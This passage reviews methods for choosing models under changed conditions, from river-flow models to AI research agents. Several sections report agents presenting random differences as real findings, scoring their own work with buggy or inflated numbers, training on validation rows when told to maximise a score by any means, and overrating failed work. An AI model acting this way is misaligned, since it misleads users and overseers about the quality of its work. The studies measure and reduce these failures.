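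The failures clustered in certain regions, but the researchers often couldn't explain why. They found no clear reason for the many temperature failures in France. In Denmark, GR6J and MIKE SHE both tended to fail in slow-responding basins with much groundwater, which suggests that both models represent changes in groundwater over several years poorly. The comparison between models is less certain, because hydrologists had calibrated S-HYPE mainly to get the timing of floods right, while the test measures errors in volume.

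A model can fail for reasons unrelated to its equations. A drifting gauge, a new reservoir or a change in land use can all make the bias vary with the climate. Temperature is especially prone to this because it has risen over recent decades and will correlate with anything else that changed steadily over the same years. A weak relation can also be statistically significant without mattering much. Nicolle and colleagues note that a model with a small bias that varies with the climate may be better than one with a large constant bias, so a selector shouldn't automatically reject models that fail.

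Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a model will be reliable either. The test covers only the range of climate on record, so it can't show how a model would behave in a hotter or drier one. It could catch the change in the second basin only if the flow record included the drought and the years after it. It can't be run in an ungauged basin.

### Disagreement among models

If two models give very different predictions for the same day, at least one must be wrong. Write a and b for the predicted flows and y for the true flow. Then:

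|a − b| ≤ |a − y| + |b − y|

If two models predict flows of 40 and 100 cubic metres per second, at least one is off by 30 or more, whatever the true flow is. Agreement gives no such minimum error. If both predict 60 and the true flow is 100, they agree, but both are 40 too low.

Agreement does limit the cost of choosing the wrong model, because the same inequality can be rearranged:

|a − y| − |b − y| ≤ |a − b|

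The left side is how much worse model a does than model b on that day. If all the candidates' predictions are within 5 cubic metres per second of each other, picking the wrong model can't add more than that to the absolute error. A user can therefore put an upper limit on selection regret without observing any outcomes, though every candidate may still be badly wrong.

Hydrological models often share errors, as the three bucket models of Coron and colleagues did in drier decades. In Denmark, GR6J also failed the Robustness Assessment Test in 57% of the basins where MIKE SHE failed it. Some of that overlap must be chance, since GR6J failed so often there, but the result shows that adding a much more detailed model doesn't ensure that the models' errors will be independent.

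Models of the same type, trained on the same data, are even less independent. Meyer and Pebesma mapped how much the predictions of the 500 trees in a random forest differed, and found that the pattern did not match that of the true error. Beyond the range of the training data, the trees tend to give similar predictions, so the differences can stay small as the error grows.

Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M, a monitor that searches for disagreement between a classifier and alternatives that also fit the training data. They train a network whose last layer is a probability distribution over weights, from which the software can draw many such alternatives. The monitor takes a batch of familiar cases, finds the alternative that disagrees most often with the main model, and records the rate of disagreement. It repeats this for many batches to establish the normal range. In deployment, it does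 the same with a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if the rate is above the 90th percentile of the familiar ones. For example, if that percentile is 25% and one alternative disagrees with the main model on 7 of 20 new patients (35%), the monitor raises an alarm.

By design, about 10% of batches from unchanged conditions set off a false alarm. The team compared D3M with seven other methods at the same false-alarm level, on three datasets where the model was known to perform worse: heart disease at other hospitals, a new set of test photographs (CIFAR-10.1) and tumour images from another hospital. The table gives the share of batches each method flagged, first with 10 cases per batch and then with 50.

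| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Tumour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tests for a change in the data | 9–15% / 27–98% | 2–24% / 4–12% | 3–42% / 23–89% |
| Deep ensemble | 13% / 64% | 33% / 68% | 14% / 82% |
| Detectron | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |

A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, and Detectron is an earlier monitor that trains new models to disagree. With 10 cases, several methods detected the heart disease shift hardly more often than they would have raised a false alarm. Tests that look for a change in the data did worst on the photographs. The new photographs closely resemble the old ones, and even with 50 of them these tests rarely detected a shift that reduces accuracy. Methods based on disagreement did much better on the photographs.

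D3M's results varied a lot between training runs. With 20 heart disease patients, it detected 25% of shifts on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Unlike Detectron, it doesn't need the original training data or further training during deployment.

A useful monitor must also ignore harmless changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a shift in an input that is pure noise. Nguyen and colleagues tested their monitor, D3M, on hospital records from 2018 onwards, in which the data changed over time but a model trained on earlier records lost little accuracy. D3M had a low false-alarm rate on these records compared with the other methods. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more older patients, accuracy fell clearly and all the methods detected the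 shift. D3M's theoretical guarantees depend on assumptions about the kind of shift and how the true labels behave, which a user can't verify from the inputs.

### Prediction intervals under shift

A model can output a range instead of raising an alarm. Conformal prediction builds this range from the model's errors on held-out data. If 95% of those errors are at most 12 cubic metres per second, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 12, with a small correction for the number of held-out cases. On average, at least 95% of new outcomes will fall inside such intervals if the new and held-out cases are exchangeable, as if all were drawn from the same source in random order.

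In this simple version, the interval is equally wide for every case, whether or not the basin is familiar. The 95% is an average over all cases, so the share of cases the interval covers may be much lower for one kind of basin.

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) fitted random forests to nine standard datasets and built 95% prediction intervals. They then reweighted the test data to shift the inputs along their main direction of variation, while keeping the relation between inputs and outcome the same. Even small shifts often pushed the share of outcomes inside the intervals below the guaranteed 95%, sometimes far below.

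One repair is to reweight the held-out errors. If heavy storms make up 10% of the held-out days but 30% of the days in the new region, each error from a heavy storm counts three times as much as before. This restores the guarantee if the user knows these ratios and the relation between inputs and outcome hasn't changed. With many inputs, the ratios are hard to estimate, and in the second basin the relation would be different.

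Cauchois and colleagues take a different approach, which allows the relation to change as well. The user picks a limit ρ on how far the new distribution may be from the old one, and the method finds the widest interval that any shift within that limit could require. In practice this means using a higher percentile of the held-out errors. With one common measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, an interval built from the share β of the held-out errors still covers at least this share of new outcomes, apart from a small correction for sample size:

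β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

To keep 90% coverage with ρ = 0.05, the user needs β = 0.961, so the interval uses the 96.1st percentile of the errors instead of the 90th. With ρ = 0.5, it uses the 99.2nd.

The guarantee depends on ρ, which the user must choose before seeing any outcomes. Cauchois and colleagues offer a way to estimate a plausible value from existing data, but they call it a heuristic. The guarantee also can't cover errors larger than any the old conditions could produce, because a distribution that includes them is infinitely far from the old one by this measure. If the model never missed by more than 50 cubic metres per second in the old climate and now misses by 80, no choice of ρ would have been large enough.

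### What checks on inputs cannot detect

The second basin passed the distance check because its inputs looked familiar. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why every other check that uses only inputs would have passed it too. Any such check calculates a quantity T(X) from the inputs X. If the distribution of X stays the same, so does the distribution of T(X), even if the relation between X and the outcome Y changes. A check with a 10% false-alarm rate will therefore flag 10% of the changed cases, which is no better than chance.

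Checks that use the model's predictions, its uncertainty or its disagreement with other models also miss a change in only the relation between inputs and outcomes, because fixed models calculate all of these from the inputs. The paper reports a test of its own monitoring system on data from two domains in which only this relation changed, and every indicator changed by exactly zero. It also cites a 2024 benchmark by Lukats and colleagues, in which detectors that don't use labels missed such changes unless the inputs shifted as well.

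*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a similar result for models that rank company shares. When only the relation changes, no combination of the predicted errors for individual shares can detect the new regime better than chance. An AI agent's stated confidence has the same limit if the agent has seen only the inputs. Checks on the model alone, such as measuring curvature or calculating an LSTM's runoff ceiling, use no data from the new conditions, although the ceiling can still rule out a model for floods above it.

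Many real changes affect both the inputs and their relation to the output. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts these mixed cases among those that a check without labels can detect. In a drought, low rainfall would trigger an alarm even if the check couldn't detect the change in the basin's response. But the alarm may stop too early, because a changed response can outlast the drought, as it did in many of the Victorian basins that Trotter and colleagues studied. Once normal rain returns, the inputs look familiar again, and the check would pass a model that is still wrong.

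### What a few measurements add

Measured outcomes from the new site remove this limit, and a few may be enough to reveal a large bias. Suppose a model's errors normally vary by about 20% from one storm to the next, and it now overestimates the flow by 40% on average. The average error over four storms has a standard error of 20%/√4 = 10%, so the bias would be four times the standard error. A bias of 10% would take about 16 storms to reach twice the standard error. Four readings on consecutive days would provide less evidence than four separate storms, because the model's errors on those days are likely to be similar.

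The timing of the measurements also matters, because readings from a dry summer can't show whether a model will work in a flood. To choose between two models, a hydrologist should measure on days when their predictions differ. If model A predicts 10 cubic metres per second and model B predicts 20, a reading of 19 favours B. If both predict 12, the same reading shows that both are wrong but hardly helps to choose between them.

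A few flow measurements are better for rejecting a model than for picking the best of a large pool. With 78 candidates and five measurements, some model will probably fit all five by luck. Comparing the measurements with several candidates' predictions is still useful, because another model may now do better even if the selected model's error hasn't grown.

Meyer and Pebesma recommend using the dissimilarity index to plan new sampling, so it can help planners decide where to put a temporary gauge. Planners using the index would choose the first basin, because it is unlike the training data. To choose the second, they would need other knowledge, such as a record of the drought or a local report that the stream now runs low after rain.

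Software can organise such comparisons once the outcomes exist. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) describes a library for health data with two parts. One measures how much the data differ between periods or hospitals and can work from inputs alone. The other requires outcomes, trains a model on each period or hospital and tests it on the others. If a model predicts well within one hospital and badly at the next, there is a problem even if the inputs look alike. However, the library trains its own tree-based models, so a user would still need to score the selected model and its rivals on the same outcomes.

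## AI agents that choose and test methods

An AI agent can run any of the checks above, but it decides whether to run them. It also sets the terms of the comparison, so its choice of model can go wrong before it compares any models.

### What an agent decides for itself

Fang and colleagues asked an agent whether an LSTM uses recent flow measurements better as an extra input or as a correction to its internal state. The agent chose to use all 531 basins in its data, train on 1999–2008, select models on 1980–1989 and evaluate them on 1989–1999. It compared three models, assumed that flow measurements arrive one or five days late, and judged the two approaches by the median difference in NSE across basins. Every basin appears in all three periods, so the result applies to new years on gauged rivers. This split suits the question because only gauged rivers have recent flow measurements. It would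 be wrong for choosing a model for ungauged basins, but the agent's scores would look just as good.

An agent can also write its own candidates. Here it wrote the LSTM with a corrected state, which the toolkit didn't include. The candidate pool is therefore open-ended in principle, but agents mostly recombine known methods. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had a language model classify 540 solutions that AI models submitted for machine-learning research tasks. All of them tuned, combined or modified published methods, and none had a component new to the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions.

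Selection regret is harder to interpret when the agent decides which models to try. An agent that tries only one model has zero regret by definition, however bad the model is, so evaluators also need to compare the agent's choice with models it didn't try.

Two runs of the same agent may make different choices. Fang and colleagues cite three studies in which several agents given the same data and research question reached different conclusions.

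### Random differences reported as findings

Fang and colleagues tested whether an agent's conclusions followed from its own results. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave it four questions:

- how to improve a neural network called SWAN in basins not used in training
- how to use data on reservoir releases to simulate the flow below a dam
- how the number and mix of training basins affect an LSTM
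- whether recent flow works better as an input or as a correction

The agent studied each question once under each of three harnesses. The first was Codex as supplied. The second added HydroMind's modelling tools, which train and score models through fixed commands and store the settings and predictions of every run. The third also added a written research procedure.

The 12 experiments produced 84 claims that one model or approach was better than, worse than or similar to another. The researchers recomputed each difference from the agent's predictions and read the code to see whether it made the comparison that the agent described. The table shows how many claims failed at least one of these checks.

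| Question | Codex alone | With tools | With tools and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen basins; number and mix of training basins | 0 of 7 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 22 |
| Flow below a dam | 6 of 9 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Recent flow as input or correction | 1 of 7 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 14 |
| All claims | 7 of 23 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2 of 41 (5%) |

All 13 failed claims treated random variation as a real difference. In one, the agent reported that a model had reduced the mean absolute error by 0.033 mm per hour, which was within the statistical uncertainty. One of the 13 also compared different groups from the ones it named. For ten of the 13, the agent had no statistical test, confidence interval or rule for how large a difference had to be to count. Since hydrological models are often nearly tied, an agent that reports every difference will often name a winner when the data don't support one.

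The study doesn't show whether agents can reliably judge if a method will transfer to unseen basins. No claim failed on this question, but the agent chose its own evaluation basins, and the researchers checked its claims only against its own results. A claim about unseen basins could therefore pass even if those basins closely resembled the training basins.

### Deciding in advance what counts as better

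Under the third harness, the agent had to write a research design before it ran any model. In all four experiments with this harness, it wrote acceptance criteria, the conditions a result had to meet before the agent could claim it. It did this in none of the other eight experiments.

For the question about recent flow, the agent required a statistically significant median NSE difference of at least 0.01. The KGE results had to agree, and missed flood peaks could worsen by no more than 0.02. This rule prevented the agent from seeing a difference of 0.003 and then deciding it was enough. In this experiment, 13 of 14 comparisons had a significance test, compared with none of the 13 under the other two harnesses. Across all four questions, the share of claims with some statistical support was 48% for Codex alone, 53% with the tools and 83% with the procedure. The tools made every number traceable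 to a run, but they didn't make the agent check whether a difference was large enough to report.

The procedure also required the agent to record changes to its design. In one experiment, a new training setup lowered the validation loss, but its training years overlapped the validation years. The agent noted the overlap, discarded the result and separated the periods. In another, one model ran out of memory. The agent halved the batch size (the number of examples processed at once) for all the models and repeated all nine training runs to keep the comparison fair.

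The fall in failed claims from 30% to 5% probably overstates the benefit. Much of the fall comes from a change in the mix of claims. Two questions produced no failed claims under any harness, and they accounted for 22 of the 41 claims under the third harness but only 7 of 23 for Codex alone. On the dam question, the share of failed claims fell only from six of nine to two of five. Each result also comes from a single experiment per question, with one language model.

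Both remaining failures were on the dam question. The agent's criterion there required the model's water balance to close but set no minimum for how much more accurate one model had to be than another. This fits the idea that a criterion helps only if it covers the comparison being made, although two claims are little evidence.

Fang and colleagues developed HydroMind, offer licences for it and did the rechecking themselves. The earlier studies they cite disagree about how much a harness matters. In one, the language model explained far more of the agents' behaviour than the harness did. In another, verification tools changed agents' behaviour, but written prompts to verify did not. In a third, accepting only claims with recorded evidence cut unsupported claims from about 13.3% to 4.9%.

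Requiring a gain to exceed random variation also doesn't test whether it transfers to new conditions. An NSE gain of 0.02 can be statistically significant across 500 familiar basins and disappear in a drier region. The agent or its user would have to require the gain to hold in a withheld region or in the driest years.

### Agents calibrating a flood model

In *HydroAgent*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents the narrower task of calibrating CREST, a rainfall–runoff model that the US National Weather Service uses to forecast flash floods. They tested nine language models available in April 2026. In each of up to 20 rounds, the agent changes CREST's parameters, runs simulations with up to ten sets of them, and compares the results with the recorded flow.

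The test used about two months of flow data from each of four gauges. The abstract gives the models' mean best NSE across the four gauges as −0.16 to 0.75. However, the results section gives these figures for a single gauge, on a basin of 329 square kilometres, and GPT-5 scored slightly below that range. The table shows the results for that gauge.

| Language model | Best NSE | Rounds used |
|---|---|---|
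| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.75 | 20 |
| Gemini 3-flash | 0.73 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1-pro | 0.63 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-pro | 0.61 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5-pro | 0.25 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.16 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | −0.19 | 3 |

An experienced hydrologist, using a statistical method to search the parameters, reached 0.85, which no agent matched here. Across all four gauges, only Opus 4.7 matched the expert, and only on the largest basin. The results for the other three gauges are less certain because an appendix describes them as still to be evaluated.

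Several agents stopped with most of their rounds unused. This could only hurt them, because more rounds can't lower the best score so far. But Gemini 3.1-pro came within 0.04 of Opus 4.6's score after one round instead of 20, so the number of rounds doesn't explain all the differences. Some agents also correctly saw that the simulated flow had the wrong shape after a flood, but changed how fast water moves along the channel when they should have changed how the soil stores and leaks it.

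Li and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in two stages. They first trained it to imitate 73 calibration runs, which they call expert examples although GPT-5 produced them. They then used reinforcement learning on ten rivers, with a reward based mainly on the NSE of the model's simulations. The table shows its best NSE on the four test gauges.

| Basin area (km²) | Untrained | Imitation only | Both stages |
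|---|---|---|---|
| 329 | 0.65 | −17.53 | 0.68 |
| 2,033 | −0.15 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 3,209 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 40,792 | −1.41 | −2.27 | −0.84 |

Training by imitation alone made the model worse on three of the four gauges. The model learned the form of a calibration but ran only one to four simulations, compared with 13 to 16 for the untrained model. After practice with simulator feedback, it again made repeated attempts, and the mean NSE rose from −0.14 without training to about 0.2 with both stages. On the largest basin, 17 times the size of any of the ten practice basins, the trained model still did worse than a constant forecast of the mean flow. On the smallest basin, even the untrained model scored far higher than GPT-5. An agent's score in this test therefore depends heavily on how long it keeps working.

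These gauges were "held out" only in the sense that the small model had not trained on them. Every agent could see the recorded flow while calibrating and was scored on the same two months. The results therefore show how well agents can fit a record, but not whether the parameters would work in the next flood or whether an agent would detect that they might fail.

### A gauge below a dam

An agent can also get a good fit to the wrong record. In *AQUAH*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) built an agent that turns a plain-language request into a CREST simulation and a written report. In one step, a language model looks at maps of a basin and selects the gauge that best represents the basin's natural outlet. Its instructions were to exclude any gauge on or below a reservoir and to check the choice again at the end.

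The researchers ran this step ten times for each of three models on each of three basins. On the simplest basin, all three models nearly always picked the correct gauge. On a basin with competing tributaries, Claude Sonnet 4 was right nine times, GPT-4o six times and Gemini 2.5 Flash never. On the third basin, most runs across the three models chose a gauge immediately below a dam, though GPT-4o avoided it in four of its ten runs. Another passage in the paper describes this mistake as occasional.

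Such a mistake could easily go unnoticed. Flow below a dam depends on both rainfall and when operators release water. If the simulation leaves out the reservoir, calibration can partly imitate the releases by changing soil and channel parameters. The fit may look acceptable, but the parameters then misrepresent the basin above the dam.

The models may have missed the reservoir on the maps rather than misunderstood the rule. Yan and colleagues suggest adding maps that mark reservoirs. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. HydroMind's dam question doesn't settle this, because the question mentioned the reservoir.

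### Choosing which entry to submit

Researchers can use machine-learning competitions to measure how much an agent loses by picking the wrong one of its own models. MLE-bench contains 75 past competitions from Kaggle. In each, an agent builds models from the training data and submits one set of predictions. It earns a medal if its score would have won one against the human competitors.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the share of runs that won medals would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if agents had chosen their final entry by its test score instead of its validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports this figure and examines its causes. The agents had already built the better entries, so the loss came entirely from selection. The experiment did not introduce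 a change of region or period.

In the earlier systems, agents wrote their own evaluation code and reported their own scores. They could split the data differently for each candidate, so a model could rank first because its validation rows were easier. Bugs could also inflate scores, sometimes giving a candidate a perfect validation score that no later candidate could beat.

The AIRA2 system takes evaluation away from the agent. It splits the labelled data once, at random, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final entry. The agent never sees the labels in the last two parts. Separate software scores every candidate on the same rows and gives the agent only the score from the search part.

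On 30 of the competitions, agents that evaluated themselves beat an average of 56.8% of the human field after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72 hours. With the fixed evaluation, they beat 71.8% and 76.0%. Always choosing the best entry would have added only about four percentage points at either time.

Choosing the final entry by its score on the search data worked almost as well as using the data set aside for that choice. If the agents had been fitting their models to quirks of the search data, scores on that data should have become a worse guide as the search went on. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute most of the earlier decline to noisy, inconsistent evaluation.

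The gap of 9 to 13 points applies to agents from 2025, and medal rates have risen a lot since then. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 57 of the 75 competitions, or 76%, from one run with a 48-hour budget. This shows that agents now build better entries, but a medal rate doesn't measure how often an agent failed to submit its best entry.

Fixed evaluation also can't correct a data split that holds out the wrong data, such as random rows when the model is meant for new basins.

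### Why agents often don't overfit

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer evidence that agents can reuse validation data many times with little harm. They attribute this to successful strategies usually being simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details about particular validation rows.

They tested this on eight datasets, including census records, photographs and text. One agent, the explorer, tried up to several hundred models and saw a validation score for each. Whenever it found a new best model, another agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent then received only this summary, the training data and some starter code. In 38 of 41 cases, its model came within 5% of the explorer's validation score or beat it.

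In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. It did as well as or slightly better than an explorer that saw full scores, on all eight datasets. This limited feedback also allows a mathematical guarantee. For classification, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a chosen model's validation accuracy and its true accuracy is at most:

ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

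Here n is the number of validation rows and N is the number of different feedback sequences the agent could have received. With the training data and any random numbers fixed, each sequence leads to one model, so there are at most N models the agent could have ended with. By the formula, the validation data are unlikely to be misleading about any of them.

Suppose an agent may submit up to 50 models and stops at its seventh improvement. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six among the remaining 49 submissions. With 5,000 validation rows and δ = 0.05/7, the formula gives ε = 4.7 percentage points. In the experiments, a tighter version of the bound gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps were at most 1.9 points.

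The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Some agents had trained on the validation rows. A fresh agent with a summary of 128 tokens failed to reproduce the validation result in all 38 cases, and in only six of the other 64. Failure to reproduce a result can therefore indicate this kind of overfitting.

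This evidence can be reconciled with the medal gap because the setups differed. Bertran and colleagues used fixed validation sets with at least 5,000 rows and kept the scoring outside the agent's control, while the agents in the earlier competition studies changed their splits and scored themselves. Both sets of results support using large, fixed validation sets that the agent can't read.

Neither helps with a change of conditions. Bertran and colleagues assume that the training and validation data come from the same distribution, and their guarantee concerns new cases from that distribution. Write L_old for a model's true loss under the old conditions. Then:

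L_dep − L_val = (L_old − L_val) + (L_dep − L_old)

The guarantee limits the first bracket, the luck of the validation sample, but not the second, the effect of the new conditions, which can be any size. A short strategy can still fail to transfer. In the artificial signals that Gagnon-Audet and colleagues built, "use the low frequencies" completely describes a model that does well in validation and fails in deployment. A fresh agent given that instruction would reproduce the validation score exactly.

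### Skill at choosing experiments

Better agents might still avoid such mistakes by running more informative experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this skill separately from coding. In TasteVal, the model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent carries them out. There are eight machine-learning research tasks, each with up to 40 hours on a powerful graphics processor. The main measure is:

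compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

The multiplier is the time an expert needs to reach a score divided by the time the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. The comparison uses the best expert attempt on each task, drawn from 24 recruited experts with at least two per task. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

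Models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. HydroMind's agent had the same weakness, so an agent with a strong record of finding good models may still mistake a chance difference for a real one.

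In the main test, the validation and test data come from the same distribution, so a model can trust its validation score. Jaffe and Sherburn also made harder versions of four tasks. They removed the validation set and the scoring rule, and told the model only that hidden data would determine its score. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts also had the normal version, which puts the models at a disadvantage in the comparison.

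Both models built their own evaluation data in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the test scores poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. An agent choosing a model for an ungauged basin would need to do something similar, such as testing its candidates on gauged rivers in a comparable climate.

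But Jaffe and Sherburn tested how agents work without a scoring rule, and did not introduce a known change of region or period. Auto-MD-bench comes closer to testing such a change, since it evaluates research agents on new hospitals and later years.

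## Whether AI agents know when a method will not transfer

An agent that chooses a model for an unfamiliar river needs three separate abilities: predicting whether it will succeed, noticing when an assumption behind its method fails for that river, and responding by declining to answer, switching methods or asking for data.

Suppose a user wants the daily flow of a stream below a glacier, and every model in the agent's toolkit leaves out glacier melt. The agent may correctly predict that it can calibrate a model to score well on the gauged rivers nearby. It may still not realize that the word "glacier" in the site description means the model won't transfer to this stream. Or it may mention the problem in its notes but deliver the numbers without a warning. Most of the evidence concerns agents' predictions of success, usually on programming tasks.

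### Overconfidence and discrimination

An agent is overconfident if it succeeds less often than it predicts. If it estimates a 90% chance of success before each of 100 tasks and completes 60, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Because it gives every task the same estimate, its estimates also can't be used to predict which 40 will fail.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to the tasks that will succeed than to those that will fail. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve):

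AUROC = P(a random success has a higher estimate than a random failure) + ½ P(the two estimates are equal)

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows three agents that each complete 60 of 100 tasks.

| Estimate on the 60 successes | Estimate on the 40 failures | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30 points | 0.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 85% | 31 points | 1 |

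An agent that estimates 60% for every task isn't overconfident, but its estimates don't help a user decide which results to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any constant estimate. The agent that estimates either 95% or 85% is the most overconfident of the three, yet a user who knows its record could send every 85% task to a person. Subtracting 31 points from all its estimates would remove the overconfidence and leave the discrimination unchanged. A water agency with one temporary gauge and a thousand ungauged basins needs discrimination to decide where to put the gauge.

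### Predictions before and during a task

In one of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were generally no better at estimating their chances, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose.

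In another experiment, a model was offered nine tasks in a row. It earned $1 for each task it accepted and solved, lost $1 for each it accepted and failed, and could see the results of its earlier tasks. It could solve about half the tasks on offer, so accepting everything would break even on average. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. All the models remained overconfident, even after repeated failures.

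The models' decisions mostly made sense given their own estimates. A model that puts its chance of success at 0.7 should accept the task, because it expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = $0.40. If its true chance is 0.5, the expected gain is actually zero. Sonnet 3.5 didn't get better with experience at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail, so its profits must have come from turning down the tasks it already rated lower. In both experiments the models had to answer without hidden reasoning, because they could otherwise have solved the task before giving an estimate.

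In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their estimates rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but they also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at the end than at the first step at telling the tasks they would solve from the tasks they would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

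### Estimates before and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used the same language model to attempt 100 harder software tasks and, in a separate agent, to estimate the chance of success before and after each attempt. Before the attempt, the estimating agent could read the code but not run it. Afterwards, it could also see the proposed solution.

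| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after the work, when told to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

None of the three models got better at telling successes from failures after seeing the solution. All three got slightly worse, but with 100 tasks none of these differences is statistically significant. In one case, the judging agent first gave a 45% chance of success because the solution needed the exact name of a browser setting that it couldn't look up. After reading a plausible solution, it raised the estimate to 82%, and the solution failed. An agent can likewise become more confident after seeing a simulated river flow, since that usually looks plausible too.

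Telling the judging agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates by about the same amount on successes and failures, so subtracting a constant would have worked about as well. For the other two models, it lowered the estimates more on failures, though these differences could be due to chance.

Agreement between models was also a poor guide to whether a task would succeed. In 87% of cases, the three models made the same prediction before the work began, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

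Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through the work, which mostly fell as the work went on, unlike those of the Sonnet models in the earlier study. The difference may be because the judging agent was watching work it had not done itself. The falling estimates were no more informative, because they fell by similar amounts on successes and failures.

### Models from the second half of 2026

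Overconfidence is no longer universal. The table gives the mean stated probability minus the actual success rate in three recent studies.

| Task | Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | GLM-5.2 | 13 to 15 |
| Command-line tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | 38 to 41 |
| Answering questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Naming a text's author | Claude Opus 5.5 | −2 |
| Naming a text's author | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 |
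| Naming a text's author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38 |

The command-line results come from *Blind Spots* by Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), who asked the model for an estimate before it took any action. The question-answering result comes from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which found that Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was close to accurate. The authorship results come from *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). The tasks differ too much to rank the models, but the newest Claude models tend to be the least overconfident.

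An agent that usually underrates its work can still greatly overrate it when it fails. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch and then score their own work. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50% on hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. But on one very large program, both agents estimated about 70% when their actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

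Suvarna and colleagues also tested something close to model selection. They had each model rate 32 attempts at a task, all made by Qwen3.5-9B, and picked the attempt it rated most likely to have succeeded. On the easier of two benchmarks, random picks succeeded 42% of the time, those of two small models 54% and 55%, and GLM-5.2's 65%. Perfect picks would have succeeded 85% of the time. The attempts contained error messages and test output, which an agent doesn't have when selecting a model for an ungauged river.

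Training can improve the estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent in simulated environments with a reward that included the term:

1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated probability of success, and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expected reward is highest when c equals the true probability. After training, the agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Nearing and colleagues found something similar with rivers. Basin attributes helped predict how well each of the two flood models would do, but not which would do better.

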